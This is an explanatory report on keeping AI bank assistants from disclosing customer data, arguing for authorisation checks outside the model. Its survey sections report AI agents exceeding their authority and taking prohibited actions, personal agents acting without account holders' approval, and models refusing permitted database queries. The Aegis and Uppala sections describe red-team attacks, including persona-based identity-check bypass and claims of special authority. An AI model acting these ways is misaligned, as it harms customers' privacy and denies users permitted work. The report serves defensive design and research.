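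Three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters learned to refuse nearly all unauthorised requests across five datasets. In a separate test with questions about hazardous science, users with the wrong permission got answers at most 0.27% of the time, even when they tried several kinds of persuasion. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, was less reliable when users had no permission at all, answering 6.5% of ordinary requests and up to 9.1% of adversarial ones.

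This protection lowered accuracy on permitted general-knowledge questions by 3 to 10 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model. Accuracy on tool calls stayed within one point. When Li, Liu and colleagues inserted false statements into the written check, the model refused a valid request. The check therefore controlled the answer, so a model that wrongly wrote "match" would probably disclose the data.

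### Refusing people who may see the data

False denials are easy to miss because they cause no leak for anyone to report. In *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write queries for 319 health databases. The user had full access to every database, so any refusal was a mistake. Each database included columns for personal details such as email addresses and dates of birth. The researchers sent each prompt five times and counted it as refused if the model refused even once.

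Llama 2 refused up to 97% of prompts when its instructions emphasised ethics. It refused 58% even when the question needed no personal data, so sensitive column names alone were apparently enough to trigger a refusal. Llama 3 refused up to 18% of questions that combined personal details with sensitive information, and Llama 3.1 refused up to 9%. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused less than 1% in every configuration.

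Telling the models that they had permission to use the data more than doubled refusals in almost every setting with a model prone to refusing, and Llama 3 refused about 40% of the time in the worst setting. Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that the models treated the statement as an attempt to bypass their safeguards. If a current model reacted the same way, a prompt confirming Lee's right to see Lee's balance could make a refusal more likely. Some models had low refusal rates, so this weakness is avoidable.

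An operator that counts only disclosures can also choose the wrong safeguard. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tested software that learns access decisions and combines them with a list of requests it must always deny. On one document policy, the false permit rate was 30% with a checked list and 8% with an unchecked one, but the unchecked list also blocked more than half of the requests that the policy allowed. A bank with that error rate would turn away many account holders to stop a smaller number of intruders.

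### How much better are the newest models?

Recent frontier models follow explicit prohibitions more often than the older models above. In Zhao and Lin's office tasks, GPT 6 Astra took a prohibited action in under 1% of suspicious runs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-management systems and included 165 tasks with at least one forbidden action or protected record. Across sixteen runs of those tasks, or 2,640 attempts, agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time. They completed the whole task correctly only 66.8% of the time, so most failures came from unfinished or faulty work rather than from broken prohibitions.

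Models often reach the right outcome without following the required process. *CXBench* (2026) gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in banking, health care and other regulated fields. They reached the right outcome in 69.29% of attempts, but they also followed the required process in only 13.81%. That process might include giving a customer a legally required notice. A bank that inspected only the final result would miss most of the breaches. The required processes cover much more than access control, so the 13.81% figure doesn't predict how often an assistant would disclose Lee's balance.

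Models also rarely infer confidentiality when nobody states a rule. *MemArena* (2026) tested personal assistants that remember facts about their owner. Models with direct access to protected facts also had information about who was asking and how close that person was to the owner. They refused only 2 of 1,095 requests they should have declined, and revealed the secret in 75% to 99% of them, depending on the model. The prompt gave no rule for individual facts, so this result measures how well models judge confidentiality without instructions, not whether they follow a stated rule.

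None of these tests directly measures Dana's case on the strongest models of late 2026. General customer-service tests also include few cases like it. In *PersonaChatBench*, only 10 of the 132 policy cases require an identity check.

### When authorisation inside the model makes sense

The strongest argument for training authorisation into a model is that the model may already hold the restricted information. A model trained on confidential reports can answer from its parameters without requesting a document, so outside software has no request to block. Li, Liu and colleagues designed their method partly for this situation. Balances change daily and belong in a database, so a bank can avoid the problem for them by keeping customer records out of the training data.

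Access rules are harder to enforce for documents that mix public and confidential information. Fazlija and colleagues give the example of a personnel file that contains office addresses and performance reviews. Blocking the file withholds the harmless addresses, but releasing it exposes the reviews. Removing the reviews may not be enough if the model can piece together their contents from other documents. They therefore want models that can identify sensitive details, to supplement ordinary access controls.

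Some rules also depend on what a conversation means. In the airline policy that Kang and colleagues studied, 29 of 43 requirements depended on the dialogue or on earlier tool results, such as whether a customer had confirmed a booking after hearing its details. The same tool call can be correct after one conversation and wrong after another, so a check given only the call must get one of the two cases wrong. When the researchers removed the conversation from the input to a version of their checker, the assistant failed every trial of the tasks that required action.

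The best role-aware classifiers had false-permit rates of 19% to 25%, which is far too high for account data. They are also trained on the access policy as it stands at one moment, and Almheiri and colleagues did not test roles that change afterwards. If Lee withdrew Dana's permission, the bank would need the change to take effect at once, without retraining a model.

Chain-of-Authorization avoids that delay by reading current permissions from the prompt, and its false-permit rates are much lower. But for documents and tools, its input already contains the labels the model has to compare, and ordinary software can compare them exactly. The policy engine in the experiment by Klisura and colleagues made exact comparisons for tables and columns, which is why it could serve as the reference for judging the models.

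Where no label exists, a model can propose one and leave enforcement to software. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) tested this with a program that decides whether to release documents. With labels written by the researchers, the program made the right decision in all 2,520 cases. With labels written by various models, it wrongly granted access in 9 to 64 of the 2,261 cases where the policy denied it, and wrongly refused access in 26 to 100 of the 259 cases where the policy allowed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly towards granting access, while GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards refusal. An operator can review such labels before any customer asks a question, which is impossible when the model decides afresh in each reply.

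## How does an authorisation layer enforce the rule?

A program that decides whether to release a document is a small authorisation layer. A bank can use the same design for account data, so that Dana's session cannot obtain Lee's balance, whatever request the model sends. The design's main principles are decades older than language models.

### Principles from early computer security

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data against the user's permissions. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

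A language model with an access rule in its prompt meets none of these requirements. Dana's messages enter the same context as the rule and can change how the model applies it. Nothing forces the model to apply the rule before each reply, and nobody can analyse its billions of parameters well enough to show that it always will. A short function that compares the logged-in user with a list of permissions can meet all three.

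In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions their work requires. They also recommended refusing access unless a rule grants it, so that a forgotten case leads to access being wrongly denied rather than wrongly granted. And they warned against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

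*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault that these principles help to prevent. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, could write to the system directory that held the billing file because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was to have users pass the compiler a file together with their own permission to use it, which this user could not have done for the billing file.

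If a bank's assistant has tools that can read every account, it is in the same position as the compiler, because a tool call uses the bank's authority to look up Lee's balance for Dana.

Language models make this fault harder to remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, by sending commands and data to the database separately. A model has no such separation because it receives both in the same context. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk of confusion but may never eliminate it, so they should limit what a confused model can do. The argument concerns planted instructions, but the same limits apply to Dana's plain question because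 they don't depend on why the model made the call.

### Dana's conversation with the check in place

Dana has logged in and asks for Lee's balance. The model produces a tool call for the balance of Lee's account, and the bank's software runs a function like this:

```
get_balance(session, account_id):
    user = session.user          # set at login, never read from the chat

    if session.last_verified is over 10 minutes ago:
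        log(user, account_id, "verify again")
        return "Please verify your identity again."

    account = find(account_id)   # may find nothing

    if account exists
       and session.scope includes "read balance"
       and rules.allow(user, "read balance", account):
        log(user, account_id, "allowed")
        return account.balance

    log(user, account_id, "denied")
    return "No account you can view matches this request."
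```

The model supplies only the account identifier and the software supplies the session, so nothing the model writes can change the user from Dana to Lee. Dana verified her identity a minute ago and her session allows balance queries, but the rules list only Lee for this account. The function therefore returns a denial, and the $13,000 balance never enters the model's context.

The function checks for recent verification first because the result depends only on Dana's session, so a request to verify again reveals nothing about Lee. It then checks the session's scope, which is the set of actions the session allows. A session that a customer opened only to report a lost card might not allow balance queries, even for the customer's own account. Finally, the function checks whether the customer owns the account or falls under an exception, such as being a registered representative.

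Every failed request for an account gets the same denial, whether the account belongs to Lee, has closed or never existed, so the message doesn't reveal who has an account. The function should also take about the same time in each case, because a faster denial for a missing account would reveal that it doesn't exist.

The function reads the current rules each time, so if Lee registers Dana as a representative or withdraws that permission, the change takes effect at the next request. If the rules database fails, the function should deny every request. It would then deny Lee's requests too until the database recovers, so the database needs to be reliable.

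The table shows what happens when Dana tries other ways of asking.

| Dana's approach | What the model requests | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for Lee's balance outright | Lee's balance | Denies the request |
| Gives a wrong figure and asks for a correction | Lee's balance | Denies the request |
| Asks whether Lee has more than $10,000 | Lee's balance | Denies the request |
| Claims in the chat to be Lee | Lee's balance | Denies the request, since the session user is still Dana |
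| Claims that an employee approved the request | Lee's balance | Denies the request, since the rules contain no such approval |
| Asks how much more Lee has than Dana | Both balances | Returns Dana's balance and denies the request for Lee's |

The wording can affect only which account and which data the model requests. Let *A* be the set of records that Dana may see. The software returns a record only if it belongs to *A*, so every customer record that the tools add to the context belongs to *A*, whatever requests the model makes. Lee's record is not in *A*, so no message can bring it into the context through these tools. In the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance *p* that the model's inconsistency releases the record is zero, so the chance of release is zero for any number of tries.

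This argument holds only if every tool that can reach Lee's record applies the check. Tools that list transactions, search statements or export documents need the check, as does the step that matches the name "Lee" to an account. Ahmed requires that the model's output never expand the set of data the user may see. Ahmed also separates permission to see a customer from permission to see a particular field, so a transfer tool can use Lee's account number without returning the balance. A tool that reports household totals needs a further rule, because Dana may be able to work out Lee's balance from them.

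### Limiting what the tools can reach

The bank has fewer checks to get right if fewer tools can reach customer data. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* in a list of security risks. The entry advises developers to give a model only the tools it needs and to avoid open-ended ones. For example, if an application has to save text to a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than one that can run any command on the computer. Similarly, a tool that returns one balance is safer for the bank than one that runs any database query the model writes.

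The software can also choose which tools to show the model in each session. It might leave out the transfer tool until Dana has passed a stronger identity check. This reduces mistakes, but the model can still write a call to a tool mentioned earlier in the conversation, so the software must also reject calls to any tool the session does not permit.

Database permissions add a barrier behind the tools. With row-level permissions, the database applies a condition to every query, such as requiring the account holder to match the current user. If a faulty tool requests every balance at the bank during Dana's session, the database returns one row, containing Dana's balance of $2,100. A request for the sum of all balances also returns $2,100, because the database removes the other rows before adding. Column permissions restrict fields, so a tool that sends newsletters could read email addresses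 but not balances.

These conditions depend on the database receiving the right identity. The bank's software has to set the current user before each query and clear it afterwards, since different customers' requests often share one connection. The query itself must not be able to change that setting. If the model writes its own queries and one of them sets the current user to Lee, the database will return Lee's row to Dana's session.

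Some answers come from documents, such as letters or notes about past calls. An assistant typically searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds the best few to the context. Ahmed notes that document systems commonly use each document's access list to filter the results before the model receives them. Filtering after the search can lose an answer the customer is allowed to see. Suppose the software selects the ten closest passages and then removes the ones Dana may not see. If all ten come from Lee's letters, Dana gets nothing, even if the eleventh came from Dana's own letter and answered the question. The empty result could also suggest that restricted letters on the subject exist. Searching only the documents Dana may see avoids both problems. To do this, the software has to store each document's permissions with its passages and update them when the document's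 permissions change.

Audit logs record what happened at each of these checks. OWASP classes logging and limits on the number of requests as ways to reduce damage, not prevent it. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually need several attempts to refine their method. A useful entry would include the user, the account, the kind of data, the assistant, the decision and the version of the rules that applied. It should leave out the balance so that the log doesn't become another copy the bank has to protect.

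### Tokens for one user and one purpose

The accounts service may run on a different computer from the assistant, so the user's identity has to travel with the request. An access token can carry it. An authorisation server issues the token after the user logs in, and the service that receives it can check that it is genuine. A narrow token for Dana's session might contain this information:

```
user:             Dana
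acting through:   the bank's assistant
valid at:         the accounts service
permits:          read balance
expires:          10 minutes after issue
```

The assistant's software attaches the token to each request. The model doesn't need to see the token and could repeat it in a reply, so the software should keep it out of the model's context.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data, uses access tokens for this purpose. Its rules of July 2026, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), begin by making authorisation optional. For services that support it over the web, the usual process has these steps:

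1. The assistant's software sends a request without a token, and the service returns an error. The error includes directions for finding the authorisation server and can list the scopes the request needs.
2. The user logs in through a browser and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server sends the assistant's software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for a token.
4. The software includes the token in every later request, and the service validates it before responding.

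Sending and checking the token with every request applies complete mediation to the connection. The rules also recommend least privilege, so the software should first request only the scopes it needs. If a later task needs more scopes, the service can reject the request and list the missing ones, and the software can then ask for a new token.

Each token also names the service that may accept it. If Dana approves a token for a shop's rewards service, the bank's accounts service must reject it. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) deployment usually involves more than a user and one application, and can cross several organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a service from passing a token it receives to another service, which needs its own. The document recommends short-lived tokens because anyone who steals one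 can make requests that look legitimate.

A valid token doesn't establish that Dana may see Lee's balance. The standard's example of a scope, "files:read", specifies a kind of action but not whose files it covers. Similarly, Dana's token can correctly permit balance queries, and the model can still use it to request Lee's balance. MCP requires services to prevent data from reaching unauthorised people, but each service has to supply its own rule for individual records. The bank therefore needs the ownership check as well as the token. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so an operator can't assume that a tool performs any check just because it uses MCP.

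*Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several newer standards that can narrow a token's authority further. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, but Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession links the token to a secret key, so a thief would need the key too. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than a fixed scope, such as permission to read one account instead of any balance. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the user's permissions through a chain of agents, so that each agent receives no more authority than the one before it.

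NIST's own guidance on agents is still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project in February to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. It would cover how organisations identify agents, grant them permissions, link them to the users they act for and record their actions. The paper asks how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which a check on each record may not settle. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, offered a summary of the comments and a collection of resources. The centre was still inviting comments and had not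 published a practical guide. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

### One service account for every customer

A bank could instead connect the assistant through a single service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. If that account can read every customer's balance, the database treats requests from Dana's session and Lee's alike. OWASP's examples of excessive permissions include a tool that should read one user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's.

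| Event | Service account that reads everything | Token for Dana's session |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests Lee's balance and the tool has no check | The database returns $13,000 | The accounts service denies the request |
| A programming error makes a tool request all balances | The tool receives every customer's balance | The tool receives only Dana's balance |
| Someone steals the credential | The thief can read all accounts until the bank replaces it | The thief can read Dana's balance for up to 10 minutes |
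| The bank reviews the database's log | The log names only the assistant | The log names Dana and the assistant |

The right-hand column assumes that the accounts service or its database also applies the ownership rule. The function in the example could use a service account to fetch balances and would still deny Dana's request, because it checks the rules first. But its check would be the only protection, so an error in it, or a new tool that skipped it, could expose every customer's data. With a token for Dana and row-level permissions, the same error would expose only data that Dana is already allowed to see.

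Service accounts are popular because they are quick to set up. NIST says that long-lived keys, similarly, are often the fastest way to get a trial version of an agent working. Such keys tend to give broad access, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. These weaknesses remain if a bank uses the trial setup when it opens the assistant to customers.

An operator that needs a service account for a job such as calculating interest overnight can create one for that job alone, with only the permissions the job requires. The assistant then does not need to use that account.

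### Why OWASP and the UK's cybersecurity agency recommend checks outside the model

OWASP advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that hold the data instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. It reasons that a model's harmful requests can have many causes, including a badly written prompt, a weak model, an invented fact or a deliberate attack. An operator can't prevent them all, but it can check the resulting requests. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app developers the same advice and recommends that the systems behind a model check both the user's permissions and the values the model supplies.

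OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For prompt injection, OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, the list's founder, also calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, because he assumes they will sometimes fail or be fooled.

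Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list, but it would not be in the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because organisations work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones become public. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that practitioners overestimate the danger. The second-place ranking of sensitive information disclosure, the risk closest to Dana's case, is better supported because the experts and the incident record largely agree. The reason to check Dana's request doesn't depend on how common prompt injection is.

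The NCSC's advice starts from a similar assumption. David C recommends fixed rules in ordinary software over trying to block malicious text, and is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because users can reword an attack in endless ways. David C also suggests that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining security risk.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The idea comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For Dana's question, dropping privileges gives the same result as the session check, because the model can then read only what Dana may read.

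The rule also helps when a stranger plants text to misuse Lee's own session, which the session check misses. If the model reads the stranger's instructions in a payment reference, its privileges drop to the stranger's and it loses access to the transfer tool. A strict version would also stop the assistant from looking up Lee's balance after reading the reference, which is a false denial. The bank could reduce such denials by withdrawing only the tools that move money or send data elsewhere.

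The NCSC's later advice adds a time limit, saying that agents should have the minimum access they need for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the agency called for tightly controlled access in interim advice, which it planned to replace with formal guidance, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the NCSC's warning that baseline protections may fail in higher-risk settings, where operators should consider further technical controls. These settings clearly include banks whose AI assistants can access customer records.

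### When an outside agent uses a customer's password

All these checks depend on the login identifying who is really making the request. In October 2026, logins at several US banks failed to do this. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that customers had given their usernames and passwords to personal AI agents that the banks had not vetted. The agents mostly followed their users' instructions, but some appeared to act without approval, including one that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

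The banks responded by restricting these agents. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on October 13 that the company would not let in just any outside agent because of the risk to clients and the bank. Charles Schwab was already blocking unauthorised agents. A Chase spokesperson told customers not to share their passwords, but said the bank supported secure data sharing through open banking providers, which connect to accounts with the customer's authorisation. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no such activity by agents.

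Suppose Lee gives a budgeting agent the password to Lee's account. The agent logs in, and the bank's software sets the session user to Lee. The function in the example then returns the $13,000, because Lee is allowed to see it and the software can't distinguish the agent's requests from Lee's. If Lee can transfer money in that session, so can the agent, and everything is logged under Lee's name. To shut the agent out, Lee has to change the password, which also shuts out any other service using it.

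With an approved read-only connection, the agent has its own credential and the bank knows that it acts for Lee. The bank can let the agent read balances but reject any transfers it attempts, and can cancel the agent's access without affecting Lee's login. The log records which requests came from Lee and which from the agent.

| What the bank can do | Agent uses Lee's password | Agent has an approved read-only connection |
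|---|---|---|
| Distinguish the agent from Lee | Not reliably | Yes |
| Block transfers but allow balance queries | Only by restricting Lee too | Yes |
| Cancel the agent's access | Only by changing Lee's login | Yes, by cancelling the connection |

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, supported read-only access as a compromise. He distinguished customer-authorised agents from cyberattacks, and argued that banks should support these agents but could stop them from making purchases or taking other actions. CBS News also reports his view that full access with a customer's password carries a different level of risk.

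Read-only access protects Lee's money better than Lee's privacy, because the agent can still read the $13,000 balance, which then enters the context of a system the bank doesn't control. If Dana also uses that agent, its operator needs its own access rule to keep Lee's balance from Dana. The bank can limit the exposure by allowing access only to the fields and accounts Lee selected, and by making the connection expire unless Lee renews it.

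Asking for approval before every look-up would give Lee more control, but NIST warns that frequent requests lead people to click "allow" without thinking. The request also has to go to the right person. If Dana asks the bank's assistant about Lee, having Dana confirm would not protect Lee, because Dana already wants the data and only Lee can consent to sharing it.

NIST considers consumer agents harder to manage than agents inside a company, because a bank has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. Standards for linking such agents to their users are still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues therefore proposed a project that would start with agents inside organisations and might later cover external agents from untrusted sources. NIST also expects customers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy, so a bank that blocks outside agents will need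 to offer a convenient approved connection.

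## How much does moving the check out of the model help, and what does it leave open?

Three experiments from 2026 compared agents with and without a check outside the model. In each, the failures the check targeted fell to zero. The experiments differ in what they checked and in how much an operator can learn from that result.

### Replacing raw records with queries

In *Aegis*, Li and colleagues built voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics firm, using seven models. One version of the agents could read customers' records directly, while the other could only send queries through an intermediary and read the results. An attacking agent based on GPT-4o then pursued five goals. For each goal, it played five characters and made ten attempts as each, with up to ten turns per attempt. The attacker had a valid customer's login details, which put it in Dana's position, except when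 the goal was to get past the identity check. A language model judged from the transcripts whether each attack had succeeded.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models, as percentages.

| Attacker's goal | Direct access to records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0 | 0 |
| Obtain private data | 13.6–27.8 | 0 |
| Gain extra privileges, such as a higher credit limit | 6.4–27.8 | 3.2–14.8 |
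| Plant false information | 3.6–18.8 | 7.2–15.2 |
| Waste resources, for example with unrelated questions | 36.8–71.8 | 44.8–71.2 |

Attempts to gain privileges became less successful against every model but still sometimes worked. Attempts to plant false information became more successful against all five closed models, with the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 3.6% to 7.2%. Li and colleagues don't explain this increase, which may be due to chance.

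They conclude that access restrictions alone can't stop the remaining attacks. This goes too far for credit limits. The mock bank's function for raising a limit may, according to its description, approve requests automatically during attack tests, so the software may have had no firm rule to enforce. A real bank could set a maximum in that function, just as it can check who owns an account. The conclusion is sounder for unrelated questions, because answering a maths problem requires no restricted data or tool.

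The zero failure rates come from limited testing. A model that never failed in fifty attempts at a goal could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Many of the published rates also aren't multiples of 2%, as they would be with fifty attempts, so it is unclear how many conversations each figure represents. Three human attackers got past the identity check more often than the attacking agent did, in 13.6% to 22.0% of attempts, but they faced only agents with direct access to records. A second attacking model and attackers that switched characters mid-conversation were also tested only against such agents. Still, the drop to zero in all seven models is what one would expect from the design.

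### Hiding forbidden tools

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether agents choose tools outside their role, such as an analytics agent issuing a refund. Each of 200 tasks made a forbidden tool look like the best choice. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some implied it, some included a claim that the user had special authority, and the rest began with a harmless step. The list shown to the model contained 71 to 182 tools.

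In the first condition, the model had no guidance. In the second, the system prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, software showed the model only the permitted tools and checked each call again before running it. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
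|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

The list helped all three models, but unevenly. When the user claimed special authority, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks without the list and 22% with it. When the task only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 52% of tasks without the list and 58% with it.

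These rates probably overstate the danger, because the experiment forced the models to call a tool every time, when a sensible agent would often refuse or ask a question. A follow-up let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the list to guide it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases. Llama made no call in 13% of cases with the list and 29% with the forbidden tools hidden, so even with the filter it usually called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job.

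On 140 legitimate requests, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% compared with the list, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's, from 19.3% to 18.6%. The software never denied a permitted call, so Qwen's drop came from how it chose among a different set of tools.

This filter alone would not protect Lee's balance, because Dana needs the same balance tool for Dana's own account. The bank also needs the check on whose record each call requests.

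### Checking a database question in stages

Ahmed tested that kind of check with 21 synthetic questions, four user roles and two data sources. One agent turned each question into a query and ran it. The other first checked the access policy, matched names only to records the user could see, checked that the query made sense for the database, and declined if it lacked information. The second agent committed no violations, compared with seven for the first, and reached the right outcome on 20 questions instead of 9. Both were 90% accurate on the questions they both answered, so the second agent's gain came from declining questions it should not answer.

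The first agent had no access check, so the result shows that a check is better than none, but not that it is better than a rule in the prompt. Ahmed also gave both agents the same ready-made interpretation of each question. They took less than half a millisecond per answer, far too little time for a language model to work out what a user meant. The experiment therefore shows that the checks worked when they received the right customer and the right kind of data, but not how often a model would supply both correctly.

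### Does a zero by construction prove anything?

Uppala removed the forbidden tools and then counted how often the models chose them, so the count had to be zero unless the software had a bug. A sceptic can fairly object that the 200 tasks add almost nothing to what the design already shows, and that 2,000 would add little more.

But the bank needs a guarantee that covers the next model and wordings nobody has tried. It can get that from the design, but not from any sample of conversations. The experiments are still useful for measuring how badly the alternatives fail and how much the check hinders legitimate users.

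The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, state the general condition. In simplified notation, let *P* be the set of effects that the approved policy allows, and *E* the set of effects that the deployed credentials and checks allow. The controls preserve the policy's restrictions if

*E* ⊆ *P*,

which means that everything the controls allow is also something the policy allows. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general permission to send email. The mail service checks that permission correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob.

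At Dana's bank, the condition depends on three assumptions:

- The policy is correct. If a clerk registers Dana as Lee's representative by mistake, the software will disclose the $13,000 every time Dana asks.
- The identity is sound. Uppala's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who has the key that signs identity tokens, and the bank's check can't help if Dana logs in with Lee's password.
- There is no other path to the data. A search index, a data export or a forgotten reporting tool can return Lee's balance without calling the function that checks.

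More elaborate designs have similar conditions. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that tracks which of a user's approvals remain valid when the instructions change. If a traveller approves a fare of up to $100 and the price rises to $120, the software asks the traveller to approve the new fare but keeps the approvals for the rest of the trip. The paper's proof assumes that the developer's rules, the facts from outside systems and the screen where the user approves an action are trustworthy.

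### Permissions broader than the task

A check that works correctly can still enforce a permission that is too broad. *AC4A* (2026), a proposal for finer permissions, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to create one calendar event. The user has to grant access to the whole calendar interface, so the agent can also read and change other events.

Agents do use such latitude. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agents exceeded their authority. Ordinary pressures in the task led them to do so more often than malicious instructions did, so protecting against attackers would not be enough.

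One remedy is to narrow the permissions for each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that leaves a tool unavailable unless the user's current request justifies its effect. If Dana asks when a branch opens, the assistant would have no access to the transfer tool. Software or a model still has to interpret the request, and misinterpreting it can make the permissions too wide or too narrow.

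### The right data for the wrong purpose

Some rules depend on why someone uses the data. A bank employee may open Lee's account to handle Lee's complaint, but not out of curiosity. The employee, the action and the record are the same in both cases, so a check on those three facts will either allow both or block both.

Database researchers have long tried to make the check account for purpose. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to Hippocratic databases, which label data with its allowed purposes at collection and filter queries against those labels. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) reports that large data warehouses have similarly used views that hide whatever the declared purpose doesn't require. But a declared purpose may be false. The bank can make a false purpose harder to use by requiring an open complaint from Lee before an employee can view the account,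 but the check still can't detect what the employee does with the balance afterwards.

An assistant can also break a purpose rule through its own answers. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers different free slots because one busy period is a confidential interview, its choice depends on information it isn't allowed to use. Each offer still looks permissible because every slot in it is free.

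Their rule compares two runs, *t* and *t*′. Suppose that both have the same request and the same permitted information, which here is the list of free and busy times. The rule then requires

out(*t*) = out(*t*′),

where out is what the assistant discloses. This is a relative of noninterference, with an exception for the information that the purpose allows.

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can enforce this rule by looking at one run at a time, unless it accepts false alarms. A single run always satisfies the equation, because it discloses the same thing as itself, so every run is compliant when judged alone. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore flags nothing and misses every violation, however intelligent it is. In an example of such a violation, nine language models acting as judges approved almost every individual action, but flagged the violation when they saw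 the two runs together.

A bank could face the same problem. Suppose Lee lets the assistant tell Dana only whether the rent will clear, and Dana asks for a good day to collect it. The assistant answers "any day" if Lee has $13,000 and "the first of the month" if Lee has $1,500. The rent would clear in both cases, so the different answers reveal more than Lee allowed.

Comparing many runs can detect this, but the evidence is only statistical if the model chooses its words at random. Blocking every answer after the model has read the balance would also work, but it would block permitted answers too. A better option in this case is to keep the balance from the model. A tool can compare the balance with the rent due and return only yes or no, so the model has nothing else to reveal. Dana must not be able to choose the amount, because the tool would then answer the threshold questions that reveal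 the balance.

### Copies that outlive the permission

Suppose Lee registers Dana as a representative, Dana checks the balance, and Lee then withdraws the permission. Dana's next request to the accounts service fails, but no control can undo what Dana has already read, and the $13,000 figure may remain in a cache, a log or the assistant's saved notes. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access blocks future reads, while stored copies need their own controls.

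*Purpose IR* (2026) separates permission to use data for a task from permission to keep it. The assistant may need Lee's balance to tell Lee whether a payment will clear, but it might need to keep only the outcome in its notes. For copies made by the surrounding systems, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends measuring how much sensitive data the logs fail to mask, scanning caches regularly and auditing who reads the logs. A cache also needs to record whose permission was used to fetch each entry. Otherwise it could return Lee's balance to Dana because Lee asked for it a minute earlier.

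### Requests that are partly permitted

If Dana asks for the household's total savings, row-level permissions limit the sum to Dana's own $2,100. No restricted data has leaked, but the answer is wrong if the assistant presents it as the household total. For this reason, Ahmed warns against silently dropping the forbidden part.

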